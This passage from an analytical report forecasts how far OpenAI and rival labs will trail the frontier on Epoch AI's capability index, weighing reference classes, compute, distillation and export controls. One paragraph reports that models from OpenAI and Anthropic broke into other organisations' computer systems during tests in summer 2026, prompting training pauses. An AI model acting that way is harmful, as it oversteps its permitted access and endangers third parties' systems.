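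The choice of date mostly affects the lower end of the range. The gaps of September 2025 give a range of 165 to 179, and those of March 2026 give 158 to 180. The upper ends agree within about two points because some rival was always fairly close to the line. The lower ends differ more, entirely because of Meta. A forecaster making this calculation in March would have had to decide whether Meta, which had released nothing better for eleven months, was still a fair comparison for OpenAI.

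This forecast assumes that the frontier trend will rise at exactly the same rate for another year, so the range covers only where OpenAI might be relative to the trend. The trend itself is considerably uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027, only four months after the date of the data, already runs from 166 to 176.

Fable 5.2's 174 points in November were at the top of the corresponding interval for its release date, about six points above the line. If the forecaster treats that gap as permanent and counts 14.2 points a year from Fable 5.2 instead of from the line, the projected frontier is 189 and OpenAI's range becomes 180 to 187. If the gap came from luck or an early release, the original range stands. One record isn't enough to tell which is right. The two ranges barely overlap, so the choice of starting point affects the forecast about as much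 as everything the forecaster has learned from the seven rivals.

The lower end of the original range also looks low for OpenAI. A score of 174 in December 2027 would only match Anthropic's score from November 2026. OpenAI was never more than three points below the line on the three dates in the table, and if it stayed that close it would score 180 to 182. The class range is wider and lower because the calculation uses no information about OpenAI beyond its membership in the class.

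### How much depends on the index

All of these gaps come from estimated scores. In the September edition, the 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and from 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. The gap between the two estimated scores is 5.2 points. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% interval for the gap would run from about one to nine points, or a lag of one to eight months.

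The errors in different models' scores are probably correlated, which would make the gap between two labs more certain than either lab's score. In an edition from mid-2026, Epoch AI gives much wider intervals, but with nearly the same shape for every recent model. The intervals for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 each run from about three points below the central score to nearly eight points above it. This suggests that a large part of the error shifts or stretches the whole scale, moving all the models together. Epoch AI does not publish an interval for the gap itself.

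Re-estimating scores can change the gap between two labs even when neither releases anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.7 points in the mid-2026 edition and by 7.1 points in the September edition. At the trend rate, Google's lag grew from just over two months to six. Re-estimation can also change which lab was ahead. With data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro two points above GPT-5.2, but in the September 2026 edition GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead.

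Such revisions happen partly because the set of benchmarks changes. Epoch AI says the index combines 41 benchmarks, and Bogaart and colleagues reported in July that seven newly added ones feed into it. A model that does well on the new tests moves up relative to its rivals, and so does its developer's past record. The count of 17 changes in the lead therefore applies only to one edition of the index.

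The gap between labs in a single field can be larger or smaller than their gap on the index. Mantell and Stewart describe Epoch AI's tests with the card game Slay the Spire, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra won 20% and 17% of runs at the hardest difficulty and the other models won almost none. Claude Fable 5.1 was three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the index, but the two did about equally well on tasks from Epoch AI staff's own work. Open-weight models failed even at the well-defined tasks in that set, so they may be further behind in practical work than their eight-point gap on the index suggests. The set had eleven tasks with one attempt each, which is too few to estimate how much further.

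Other organisations' indexes give different gaps. In September 2026 the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 equally at 53 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while the ECI, which uses a different scale, put them three points apart. After the company moved to version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* listed the same model at 57. Because the index changed, the four-point increase is not evidence of progress by OpenAI.

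Even within one version, the order depends on how much effort users set a model to put into an answer, and more effort costs more. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but at the next setting down the leading models are all tied at 62.

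## Which labs belong in the class, and how much does a lab's own record add?

The forecast for OpenAI used seven rivals, but a forecaster could defend a shorter or longer list. Up to February 2026, the widest lag among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was 7.2 months. Adding xAI, to cover the four leading US labs, raises it to 11.5 months, and adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta raises it to 19.5 months. So whether OpenAI could plausibly fall more than a year and a half behind depends on whether Meta counts as a similar lab.

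The widest lag depends heavily on which labs are in the class, because adding a lab can widen it but never narrow it. The median of the labs' worst lags changes less, from about 7 months for the four labs to about 11 for the eight.

### A few similar labs or many different ones

The March 2026 gaps of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI give OpenAI a range of 177 to 180 for December 2027, while those of all seven rivals give a range of 158 to 180. The three-lab range is narrower, but if the labs are exchangeable, a fourth lab has only a 50% chance of falling inside it, compared with a 75% chance that an eighth lab falls inside the seven-lab range.

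For a given standard deviation, the normal interval is wider when the class is smaller. A 90% interval multiplies the standard deviation by t·√(1 + 1/n), which is 7.7 with two labs, 3.4 with three, 2.6 with four, 2.1 with seven and 1.8 with twenty, so adding labs beyond seven or eight narrows the interval little. Cutting the class from seven labs to three narrows the interval only if the standard deviation falls by at least 38%. In March, that cut lowered the standard deviation from 7.5 points to 1.6 and narrowed the interval from 157–188 to 173–184.

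That advantage was gone by August. Google had fallen to 7.4 points below the line, and the standard deviation of the three labs' gaps had doubled to 3.4. The standard deviation across the seven labs had fallen to 2.5, mostly because Meta had recovered, so the broad class now gave the narrower interval. Three labs being close together on one date is weak evidence that similar labs stay close together.

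"The four leading US labs" is also a poor definition because it selects cases by their outcomes. Meta is a US lab, and the main reason to leave it out in early 2026 was that it had fallen behind.

### Labs missing from the record

The same problem arises less visibly when labs enter the class. Forecasters include DeepSeek and Moonshot because they released impressive models, and leave out labs that tried and never came close. This makes catching up look easier than it is, so a forecast range for a newcomer will be too optimistic. A lab that enters because of an unusually good model will also tend to look worse afterwards. DeepSeek was about two months behind when it released R1 in January 2025, but by March 2026 it was about ten months behind, at 11.6 points below the trend line. Neither effect matters much for OpenAI, which has been near the frontier throughout.

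Some labs also stop competing at the frontier. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all trained their own large language models. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Amazon hired Adept's leaders and Google hired Character.AI's founders, and none of the three companies has been near the frontier since. A reference class that includes only labs still competing omits these outcomes, so its range of outcomes doesn't extend low enough.

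By a rough calculation, with eight labs in the class, an exchangeable ninth lab has a one in nine chance of a worst lag above 19.5 months. If the forecaster adds the three departed companies and treats leaving the race as worse than any lag, the chance of an outcome that bad rises to four in twelve. That is surely too high for OpenAI, which is far larger than those start-ups were, and it includes only the departures that people remember. It would be sounder to list every lab that was training large models on some past date and follow all of them forward. The forecaster could then report the chance of leaving separately from the range for labs that stay.

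Models can also be missing from public scores. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score. Public scores understate a trailing lab's lag if the leading labs are holding back stronger models than it is, and overstate the lag if it is about to release a much better model. Labs may also abandon disappointing models, so a record of releases makes progress look steadier than it was. Measuring gaps on fixed dates partly corrects for this, because an abandoned model then counts as a longer wait between releases.

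To avoid choosing labs by their results, a forecaster can choose them by something that comes before the results, most obviously computing power (compute).

### How much of performance comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined whether leading developers have proprietary techniques or simply use more compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

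ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, using three periods of roughly equal length. The developer effect captures a company's average advantage at a given level of compute, and the model effect is whatever remains unexplained.

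Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Shared progress from the first period to the last added 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of one in the last.

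Developers differed by more than that. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 60 times. The estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are about 9, 10 and 13 times, but they are very imprecise. Given the standard error, OpenAI's factor could be anywhere from a fifth to several hundred. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to rank the leading labs by skill, although the developers' effects, taken together, are clearly not all zero.

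Mertens and colleagues report the developers' share of the variation in scores as 14–18% in their introduction and 14–34% in their results. The 14% is rounded from 13.7% and refers to all 809 models. For the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45% and model effects 36%, which leaves at most 19% for developers and shared progress together. The 34% must therefore come from one of the two groups of 61 they made by splitting those 122 models at the median compute. Fitting separate effects for seven or more developers to only 61 models explains some variation by chance, so 14–18% is the safer range.

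The claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes instead from Mertens and colleagues' breakdown of the scores of two models, the best in the first period and the best in the last. Compute accounted for 77% of the score for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the developer +0.3, while the model effect was −1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

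This comparison explains how the frontier rose over two years, during which the best model's compute grew about 5,000-fold by the paper's estimates. Someone forecasting a single lab wants to know why labs differ on the same date, when their compute differs far less. Among models from major developers, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth, even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for period and developer. Variation of that size could easily outweigh a tenfold difference in compute between two labs.

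Developers' skill mattered more below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and companies' own techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to this drop. On a mathematics test, the spread between efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold.

### Limits of the study

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, which have driven the frontier since September 2024. When they included those ten, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Their main results also rest on one benchmark.

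The compute figures are a more serious weakness. Developers of closed models rarely publish them, so the study took estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The study put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 operations, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's figure, the frontier's compute grew about 470-fold instead of 5,000-fold. If each tenfold increase still added 0.79 to the log-odds, compute would explain 2.1 of the 2.5 rise instead of all of it, though it would still be the largest factor.

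The study's estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute was also about 19 times Epoch AI's. The study calculated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, but DeepSeek-V3 uses only about one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token, which probably explains the difference. An error like this makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was. Excluding the LifeArchitect estimates does not settle the matter, because DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period.

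Finally, the developer effect includes copying. Mertens and colleagues count the use of "teacher models", whose outputs serve as training data for another model, among a company's own techniques, so a lab that learned from a rival's model would appear skilful. The smallest model to reach 15% was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with the original as its teacher. The compute assigned to Minitron 4B appears to cover only the retraining.

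### Narrowing the class by compute

Despite these weaknesses, compute is the best first variable for narrowing the class. It was the largest measured influence on scores, and a forecaster can estimate it before knowing how a lab's next model performs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) also gives a theoretical reason to expect compute's influence to last. It models performance as a function of spending on compute. Better chips and algorithms make a given level of performance cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also raise the performance that a large budget can buy. If all labs benefit equally, those that spend most stay ahead even as others reach the leaders' earlier level.

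Pilz and colleagues present this as a conceptual model and do not estimate its slopes. They note that the leaders' advantage shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling, and they caution that a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model.

Two models that Meta released on the same day give a rough estimate of the effect of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B used 32 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-8B. It scored 13.5 points higher on the ECI, or about nine points per tenfold increase in compute. Because the smaller model's score is very uncertain, the true figure could be from about 5 to 16. At nine points, a lab with the leader's skill but a tenth of its compute would be almost eight months behind at the recent trend rate.

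Comparisons across labs are much less tidy. These figures come from Epoch AI's mid-2026 edition:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 138 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
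| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute, though Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5's score with less than a tenth of the compute. In August 2025, a forecaster who sorted labs by the compute used for their latest model would have placed OpenAI well below xAI.

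A lab's total compute is a better measure of its effort than a single training run. The newsletter Interconnects cites two studies estimating that about 80% of compute goes to research and development rather than training the final model, with a wide margin of error. A single training run may therefore represent only a fifth of a lab's effort. Total compute is still an imperfect guide, because labs can adopt ideas that others discovered. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that researchers who talk, change jobs or reconstruct methods from public information could keep poorly funded labs competitive.

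Sorting by total compute would probably keep Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta in OpenAI's class and remove the Chinese labs, which have less access to advanced chips. In August 2026 this would not have changed the range of gaps, which was 2.0 to 9.3 points for both the four US rivals and all seven rivals. The range would also have stayed the same in March, because Meta, which had plenty of compute, had the largest gap. A forecast from the narrower class would therefore still allow for a well-funded lab falling far behind.

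### Meta's fall and recovery

Meta is a useful test of how far to trust a lab's own record. Its best model in February 2026 was still Llama 4 Maverick, which had scored 133.1 when Meta released it in April 2025. Meta trailed by 19.5 months, and at least ten of those months were time since that release.

A forecaster with only Meta's record could have extended its past progress. Meta gained 11.6 points a year from Llama 2 in July 2023 to Llama 4 Maverick, a pace that would have brought it to about 145 by April 2026. The slower pace since Llama 3.1 would have brought it to 139. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April and scored 155.1, above both projections. Meta was two months behind the first models to reach that level, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on 5 February. Measured against the trend line, it was three to four months behind.

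The class would have forecast Meta's position in August better than Meta's own record. On 1 March, Meta was 25.0 points below the line, while the other seven labs were 1.9 to 11.6 points below. In August, Meta was 9.3 points below, within the range of the others. The four leading US labs, at 1.9 to 6.0 points below, would have predicted Meta's position well on the day it released Muse Spark. They would have been too optimistic for August, when newer models from other labs had widened the gap again.

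Meta's compute and its new research organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, were public knowledge in March. They gave forecasters reason to put less weight on the Llama models, though they did not guarantee a recovery. The extent of the recovery depends on the measure. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Muse Spark 1.3 at 62 in its strongest setting, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. Only some of Meta's partners had access to that setting. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced another series and claimed state-of-the-art results on tasks that a model carries out on a user's behalf.

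### Weighing a lab's record against the class

Meta's change was so large that it is a poor basis for a general rule. A broader test uses the gaps of all eight labs on the three dates. A forecaster could have predicted each lab's next gap from its own previous gap, from the average of the other seven labs, or from the midpoint of the two. The table gives each method's average error in points.

| Prediction | Sept 2025 to March 2026 | March to Aug 2026 |
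|---|---|---|
| Lab's own previous gap | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Average of the other seven | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Midpoint | 3.9 | 2.5 |

In the first period the labs' own records did better, largely because Meta released nothing and stayed far behind. In the second, Meta's recovery accounted for half of their total error. Over both periods the midpoint did slightly better than own records, with an average error of 3.2 points compared with 3.4. Eight labs over two periods are too few to settle the best weight, and the scores come from a later edition of the index that was not available at the time. For OpenAI, however, its own gap was the better guide in both periods, with an error of 0.9 points each time compared with about seven for the class average.

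Another way to set the weight in partial pooling is to use the spreads in the study by Mertens and colleagues. If model effects are roughly normal, a 41-fold spread between the top and bottom tenths within a developer implies a standard deviation of 0.63 powers of ten. The ten major developers' estimated effects have a standard deviation of about 0.46. By these figures, the class should count for as much as about two of a lab's own releases, and a lab with ten releases should get a weight of 0.84 on its own record. That weight is probably too high, because estimation error inflates the spread between developers and a lab's successive models are not independent.

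OpenAI averaged 1.9 points below the trend line on the three dates, and its seven rivals averaged 7.4 points below it in August. If OpenAI's own record gets a weight of 0.84 and the rivals' average gets the rest, the forecast for OpenAI in December 2027 is 2.8 points below the line. That is a score of about 180, near the top of the class range of 174 to 181. A weight of one half on OpenAI's own record would give 178.

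## In what ways do the labs depend on one another?

The labs buy chips from the same suppliers, learn from each other's models, and compete for the same staff and customers. This creates three kinds of dependence, which distort a forecast in different ways. The forecasts so far don't account for this, because they count each lab as a separate piece of evidence about OpenAI.

A common shock affects many labs at once. If a chip shortage reduces every lab's progress by three points in a year, the gaps between labs stay the same, but a forecast that didn't anticipate the shortage will be three points too high for each lab. A spillover is an advance at one lab that raises progress at another. Spillovers keep followers close to the leader, so a follower's record partly reflects the leader's work and becomes a poor guide to the follower's future progress if it can no longer copy. In a rivalry, one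 lab's gain is another's loss. If two labs divide a fixed supply of chips, their total may be easy to predict even though neither lab's share is.

### Shocks that hit many labs at once

US export controls on advanced chips affect all Chinese labs. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, both Moonshot and DeepSeek were struggling to serve their users in mid-2025. The White House's decision at that time to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China therefore helped both labs. The controls also raise costs over a longer period, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that they make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups are also short of capital.

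A shock of this kind can be hard to see in any one model's score. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than a single training run. A lab can still gather enough chips for one strong model while the shortage slows its other work. The seven rivals used earlier to forecast OpenAI's score included Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so a forecaster who treats those three as independent is partly counting the effect of the same policy three times.

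A shortage of Nvidia chips, or of the fast memory that AI chips need, would also affect the US labs. Google designs its own chips, so a shortage of Nvidia's would affect it less, but Google's chips need the same kind of memory.

Investors can also change their minds about the whole industry at once. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts. A lasting loss of confidence could make it harder for every lab to raise money. Nvidia's fall doesn't show how large that effect would be, because the industry kept adding computing capacity at a growing rate.

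In summer 2026, safety problems interrupted work at the two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, at about the same time. Models from both had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press, and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

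The index shows no slowdown so far, since Claude Fable 5.2's record in November was above the trend line. This is only weak evidence that the pauses caused little delay, because much of the work on that model may have come before them, and any delay could appear in 2027 releases. Since OpenAI and Anthropic usually have the most capable models, a long pause at both would also lower the trend that forecasters use as a baseline for every other lab.

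Pauses may also depend on rivals. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If labs follow this reasoning, how far behind the Chinese labs are affects how long the leading US labs are willing to pause.

### How one lab's advance reaches another

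ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Followers read about promising methods in blog posts and can skip many experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. Specialist suppliers sell new datasets and reinforcement learning environments to the leading labs at high prices, and often sell them to others for much less some months later. ChinaTalk adds that US labs also adopt Chinese methods for using chips more efficiently.

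Staff also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Moonshot's founder had worked at Google and Meta, and larger companies hired staff from Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. A lab gives away even more when it releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Pilz and colleagues point out that others can then use the model without paying for the compute that produced it, and that the developer cannot take the weights back.

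A simple model shows how spillovers can hold a gap steady. Suppose the leader gains f points a year. The follower gains a points from its own work, plus k points for each point by which it trails, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. The gap stops changing when the follower's total gain equals the leader's:

a + k × gap = f, so gap = (f − a) / k

With invented values of f = 14, a = 8 and k = 1, the gap settles at six points, or about five months. Both labs then gain 14 points a year, although the follower's own work accounts for only eight of them. If copying stopped, the gap would start to grow by six points a year. If the leader slowed to ten points a year, the follower would eventually slow to ten as well, and the gap would shrink to two. ChinaTalk similarly argues that a US slowdown would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

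### Distillation

The most disputed spillover is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the other model many prompts and uses the answers as training examples. The US think tank CNAS (2026) explains that the developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. Labs routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and some let customers do the same.

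US labs consider it a breach of their terms of service when competitors distil their models without permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) summarised Anthropic's claim that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such exchanges. More than 13 million of these came from MiniMax, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected its efforts within 24 hours. This suggests that, at least through distillation, a new model can start helping a rival the day after its release.

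Accusations of distillation grew during 2026. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Three US security agencies also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

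US labs have a commercial interest in these claims, and outsiders cannot check most of them because nobody has independently published the account records or training data. The practice is less in doubt. In early 2025, Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks called learning from rivals "par for the course" and compared it to carmakers examining each other's engines, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*.

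Estimating how many months distillation saves is much harder. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, a US think tank, that starts from the top US labs having about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. IFP calculates that this should put the US labs about 13 months ahead, and that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's author thinks all forms of following the leading labs, taken together, save somewhat more than that.

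These figures depend heavily on how much compute is worth. At the rate estimated earlier from two Llama models, a 16-fold compute advantage accounts for 11 index points, or a little over nine months, leaving only two or three months that copying could explain. But the Llama comparison is uncertain enough that the compute advantage could account for anywhere from five to almost seventeen months, and copying for anywhere from zero to ten. The benefit of copying also varies by skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that it is especially large for capabilities where a lab lacks a full training process of its own.

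### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the US labs and the US government restricted the Chinese labs' access to data from US models and to rented computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated filters to detect distillation. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that these measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%. OpenAI said its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%. On 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule took effect that requires licences for renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies from data centres outside the US. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

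Changes in the Chinese labs' lag are a partial test of how much those labs depend on copying and on rented chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* claims that the lag may grow to as much as nine months, from three to six. The three-to-six-month figure is Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Tom's Hardware does not say who estimated nine months or how, so a forecaster should treat that figure as a journalist's guess.

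A nine-month lag would not prove much, since it is within Epoch AI's range for past Chinese models. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out in July, and that lag would have grown to about nine months by early December if no Chinese lab had released anything better. Before the rental rule existed, newer models from other labs had already moved Kimi K3 from third in Artificial Analysis's world ranking in July to ninth by mid-September. The index also changed during the autumn, and Tom's Hardware notes that some added tests put Chinese models slightly further behind.

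Reports of delays are more direct evidence, although they come from anonymous sources. One person told Reuters, in the article that The Business Times carried, that safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The rental rule could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing. Doubling the interval would raise the average time since its latest release from three months to six. If its models were as close to the frontier at launch as before, its average lag behind the frontier would grow by three months.

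When two causes act together, it is difficult to tell how much each contributes. In the simple model above, losing rented chips lowers a, the follower's own progress, and better defences against distillation lower k, the rate of copying. Either cutting a from 8 to 5 or cutting k from 1 to two-thirds eventually widens the gap from six points to nine. After six months the gap would be 7.2 points in the first case and 6.9 in the second, a difference far too small to detect with the index.

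The timing of a growing lag can help show which restriction caused it. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that limits on distillation would affect Chinese labs sooner because they use the outputs in post-training, which refines an existing model. Limits on rented computing would mostly affect pretraining, the large initial run behind a new flagship. Some operators that were already renting out computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rental rule is therefore unlikely to explain a lag that grew in October 2026, but either restriction could explain one that grows in mid-2027.

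A forecaster could also compare labs by where they get their computing power. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their work to Huawei's chips. If the rental rule matters most, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind than the other two. But this compares only four labs, and they are responding to the restrictions. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta. DeepSeek and Moonshot also turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when Anthropic tightened its defences, according to an unverified report described in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

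A lab's past successes do not show how much each cause contributed to them. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that the White House attributed Kimi K3's performance to both banned chips in Thailand and data taken from US labs.

### Competition for chips, staff and customers

The rental rule may also help the Chinese labs' competitors. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare computing power. If US labs rent it, they will gain capacity that Moonshot lost. However, the supply of chips is growing quickly, so a lab's computing power can increase even as its share falls. Rivalry therefore matters more when forecasting a lab's share of computing power than when forecasting its total.

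When a researcher moves from one lab to another, rivalry and spillover occur together, because the new lab gains knowledge and the old one loses an employee. One departure may not matter much to a large lab, but a start-up can stop competing when most of its staff leave, as Inflection did.

Labs also compete for customers, some of whom move between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the revenue pays for more compute. US labs fear that cheap imitations of their models will take customers away. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). Pilz and colleagues add that where models compete directly, the best one may earn far more than its rivals even if it performs only slightly better.

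Rival labs' results can move in the same direction. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted in December 2025 that OpenAI had declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. If such an alarm leads a lab to work faster, one company's success speeds up another's progress. The US labs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about distillation through an industry body, so they may tighten their defences against it together, which would leave the Chinese labs fewer alternatives.

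A competitor's release can take away a lab's lead, but it cannot make the lab's existing model less capable. Rivalry therefore affects forecasts of lead and revenue more directly than forecasts of capability.

### Similar mistakes and family trees

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for dependence in models' answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On average, this happened 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with 13% if models picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

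Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On Helm, a shared developer added only about two percentage points to the agreement rate. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer added almost seven points and a shared architecture almost eight, while the same increase in accuracy added five. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and again the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

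Models from different labs can share more wrong answers than random guessing would produce, even if neither lab copied the other. Random guessing is a low standard of comparison because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will also appear to make the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy more carefully. Their measure of similarity is

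κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree by chance on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every possible answer.

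Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. Comparing only across developers rules out similarity caused by a company distilling its own model, but not similarity caused by distilling a rival's. Both studies also drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so they are not fully independent.

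Other researchers use similarity to build family trees. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapted methods that biologists use to reconstruct the descent of species. It calculated distances between models from the similarity of their outputs, and the resulting trees reproduced known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models fairly well. The distances also helped predict benchmark scores. *LLM DNA* (2025) grouped successive versions of Meta's Llama and placed models roughly in chronological order without using their release dates. But a branching tree gives each model only one parent, so it can't represent a model distilled from several others.

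These studies are good evidence that models from different labs resemble one another, but they do not measure whether the labs improve at the same time. A lab could copy a rival's model a year later, and the two models would then make nearly identical mistakes. Two labs with very different models could also both start improving faster when new chips arrive. The tree in *LLM DNA* suggests that Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models changed faster than the Llama models, though a large change in a model's answers is not necessarily a large improvement.

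Direct evidence of dependence has to come from comparing labs' gains over the same periods. Between March and August 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each moved 2.3 to 2.8 points closer to the trend line, while Google and xAI fell further behind it. A common influence on the Chinese labs would explain their similar gains. But in the previous six months, Alibaba lost 4.6 points relative to the line and DeepSeek lost 2.5, while Moonshot gained 0.6. Two periods are too few to tell a shared cause from coincidence.

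## What does dependence between labs do to the forecast?

A forecaster can allow for dependence without knowing exactly where it comes from. The simplest way is to split each lab's future score into three terms:

score of lab i = expected score + C + Lᵢ

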